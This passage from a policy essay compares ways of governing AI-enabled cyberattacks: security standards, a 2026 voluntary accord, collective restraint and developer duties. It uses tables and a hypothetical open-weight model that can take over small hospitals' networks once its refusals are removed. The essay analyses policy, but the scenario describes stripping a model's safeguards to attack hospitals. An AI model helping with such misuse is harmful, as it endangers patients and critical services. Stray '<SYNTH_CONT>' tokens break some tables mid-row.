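When one of these was weak, fewer companies complied. Two principles also guided the regimes: requirements should match each organisation's risk and resources, and organisations should have a say in designing them.

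Mitch and colleagues then sketched how the US could improve security at AI developers. They judged the options as follows.

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell AI to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
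| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These are the researchers' judgements about regimes that don't exist yet. They think strict standards may be justified if AI could cause a catastrophe, while a more moderate view of the risk supports lighter rules. The table therefore doesn't help people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. The work received funding from Open Philanthropy, a major supporter of AI safety research, although RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings.

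All these options aim to protect AI companies from theft and compromise. That is valuable when a stolen model would be dangerous, but much less so when the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The same method could apply to hospitals. A regulator could require every hospital to keep an offline copy of its records, then check that staff can restore from it. RAND's principle about resources would matter a great deal here, because a fine won't help a hospital that can't afford backups.

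### Agreements to hold back

A company that slows down alone may lose customers to a less careful rival. Proposals for collective restraint try to solve this by getting several companies or countries to slow down together, with some way to check that each is doing so.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. This is much easier than slowing down, because a company can do it without giving up any sales. It would still help with coordination, since companies are more likely to keep to an agreed pace if independent evaluators can report on their rivals.

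The White House's September 2026 accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It doesn't limit the pace of AI development. On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will check that its models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its controls, and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

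Those controls address the kind of failure behind the Hugging Face attack. But each company hires its own auditor, and iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) notes that Trump called the accord morally binding, which is a much weaker constraint than a fine. Trump also says nobody can hold back AI development. The accord is therefore closer to RAND's self-regulation option than to collective restraint.

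China's developers have not signed the accord, although many attackers using ARTEX rely on Chinese models. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue with China about "super intelligence" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The governments planned their next exchange by November. These talks could eventually lead to shared limits, but so far the two sides have announced only a way to communicate, with no limit on what anyone may build or publish.

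### Comparing them on the same questions

The table compares the approaches in the forms described above. A different law or agreement could do better.

| | Risk by risk | Developer duties | Resilience | Security standards | Collective restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches unforeseen risks? | Rarely | Sometimes | Often limits the damage | Sometimes | Allows time to find them |
| Reaches open-weight models? | Yes, if hospitals apply the safeguards | Mainly before release | Yes | Little at developers, more at hospitals | Only if their developers join |
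| Assigns responsibility? | To whoever controls the safeguard | To developers | Often to nobody in particular | To named organisations | To those who sign |
| Permits enforcement? | Only with a law or contract | Yes | Only with a law or conditions on funding | Yes | Hardly at present |
| Adapts quickly? | Yes, for a known scenario | Frameworks do, laws don't | Slowly | Slowly | Slowly |
| Limits costs? | Yes, until the list grows long | Mostly, by exempting small developers | No, but brings other benefits | Not for those it covers | No, if it delays useful AI |

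The approaches that cover open-weight models are carried out at the hospital, where money and staff are shortest. Duties on developers put the cost on richer organisations, but are less effective once anyone can download the model.

Governance that can be enforced is also slower to adapt. A hospital can change its scenario in an afternoon because nobody else has to agree, but a regulator needs stable rules and time to investigate before it can fine anyone, and the models may have changed by then.

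### An open-weight model and the small hospitals

To compare what each approach would require or recommend, suppose a foreign company is about to publish an open-weight model. Training took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the company earns $200 million a year. With its refusals removed, the model can take over a typical small hospital's network from any computer inside it.

| Approach | Before release | After release |
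|---|---|---|
| Risk by risk | Test the model on a copy of a small hospital's network, and delay or restrict release if it succeeds | Hospitals close the likely ways in, separate their systems and practise working offline |
| Developer duties | Under EU law, assess and reduce the risk. Under New York's, nothing | Report serious incidents in the EU, and face fines for breaking the rules |
| Resilience | Pay for offline records, faster patching and spare capacity at nearby hospitals | Send emergency help and restore services |
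| Security standards | Inspectors check hospitals' patching and backups | Inspectors check repairs, starting with the most exposed hospitals |
| Collective restraint | Developers agree to withhold such models until hospitals have prepared | Governments share warnings, and developers delay stronger models |

New York's law wouldn't apply because the model is below its computing threshold, even though the model is easily dangerous enough to harm the hospitals. If training had taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations and the law applied, the developer would have to publish a report and disclose incidents, but its revenue is too low for the law to require a safety framework. The original model is above the EU's threshold, so EU rules would apply if the developer offered it there. The Commission could then demand that the developer withdraw the model, but criminals would keep the copies they had already downloaded.

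A risk-by-risk test would find the problem before release if somebody ran it, but the company has little reason to pay for a test that might delay its product. This is the best argument for a legal duty to test for specific scenarios.

After release, the hospitals may want to use AI themselves. Mint's *America needs a 911 line for cybersecurity*, an opinion article, proposes letting organisations under attack call the government for monitored access to closed models without the usual filters, perhaps for 72 hours. When attackers hit OpenCode, which makes a coding tool, models stopped helping the company once their safety filters intervened. OpenAI accepted the company into its access programme during the attack, but only by coincidence. Under the proposal, CISA could check callers' identities, because nearly 7,800 critical infrastructure organisations already use its free scanning service.

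Access to cyber AI models may not be enough for a hospital with two IT staff. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* points out that hospitals often lack the capacity to run such models, so OpenAI's plan would reach them through security contractors. This would provide the missing expertise but also give one contractor access to many hospitals. The ConnectWise attacks show the danger of intruders obtaining credentials that work across many customers. Any emergency scheme should therefore limit what each contractor can reach.

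### The case against each side

Critics of the risk-by-risk approach can say that it prepares defenders for attacks that have already happened, as the surprise at Hugging Face suggests. It can also fail to address the source of the danger. A thousand hospitals might each have to buy backups, hire staff and rehearse emergencies because one company published a model, a decision in which they had no say. Waiting for a detailed scenario and a convincing test also favours the developer, because the model may be public before the evidence is complete.

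Critics of broad governance can say that it produces documents without improving security. A developer could publish its framework, pass an audit and report every incident on time, and a small group of criminals could still use its model to shut down a hospital. It is also hard to show that a broad law has failed, because if attacks increase, its supporters can argue that they would have increased more without it. By contrast, if a rule requires a hospital to restore its records within four hours, failure is obvious when doctors still can't open the records after that time. Thresholds based on computing power or revenue can also burden large models that are harmless and miss small ones that are dangerous. Mitch and colleagues also warn that strict security requirements could keep small firms out of the market.

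Both criticisms are partly right. Most known AI-assisted attacks have used familiar methods against familiar weaknesses, which scenario work handles well. The developers' accidents in 2026 are much better evidence for general duties, because a hospital could not have prevented them and most outsiders could not have seen the danger.

### Combining them

Delaying a model's release and strengthening defences can work better together than either does alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 small hospitals are vulnerable to the new model, and that after its release each vulnerable hospital has a 2% chance of a successful attack every month. Developers could delay the release by six months, and the government could pay to secure 100 hospitals a month, starting now. The table gives the expected number of successful attacks over the next two years.

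| | No hospitals secured | 100 secured each month |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 480 | 110 |
| Release in six months | 360 | 20 |

With no other action, the delay only postpones 120 attacks, because the hospitals are just as vulnerable when the model comes out. If the government is also securing hospitals, the delay prevents 90 attacks for good. By these figures, securing the hospitals does far more than delay alone, but only if the government can protect 100 a month.

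Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must consider four listed systemic risks, including cyberattacks, and search systematically for others. They must then develop scenarios for each risk and decide whether it is acceptable, using criteria they set beforehand. This fixes the main weakness of voluntary scenario work, which is that developers can skip it. However, developers still choose most of the details, so the Commission needs enough expertise to recognise when a scenario has been chosen to suit the developer. The code also can't require organisations such as hospitals to install security patches.

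OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a blueprint from October 2026, asks governments to require developers, the services that host models, the organisations that offer them to the public, and users to secure the systems they control. It also asks for investment in cyber defence, including work on old problems such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", the period before advanced hacking abilities become widely available.

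The duty on hosting services could help with open-weight models. A gang that can't afford the hardware for a large model may rent access from a host, and the host could watch for signs of an attack and cut the gang off. The duty wouldn't stop anyone who runs the model on their own machines, but it would give governments another way to act after a model is released.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in this plan because it sells AI for cyber defence. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that it competes with Google and Anthropic for security customers. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for essential services, which may also create future customers. Tighter rules on hosting could also make it harder for open-weight rivals to compete. CPO Magazine suggests that OpenAI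 is perhaps the company most directly responsible for the change in the threat that it now wants others to address.

Other companies also stand to gain. Many signatories of OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* sell security products, and the listed signatories include no hospitals.

These interests are a reason to be careful about how governments spend the money, though they don't make the proposals wrong, and OpenAI has also asked for rules that would bind it. If a government funds the blueprint's defensive side, it could give small hospitals a security budget and let them choose whether to spend it on an AI product, an offline copy of their records or another person to install patches. It could then compare how quickly the hospitals that made each choice recover from a simulated attack.
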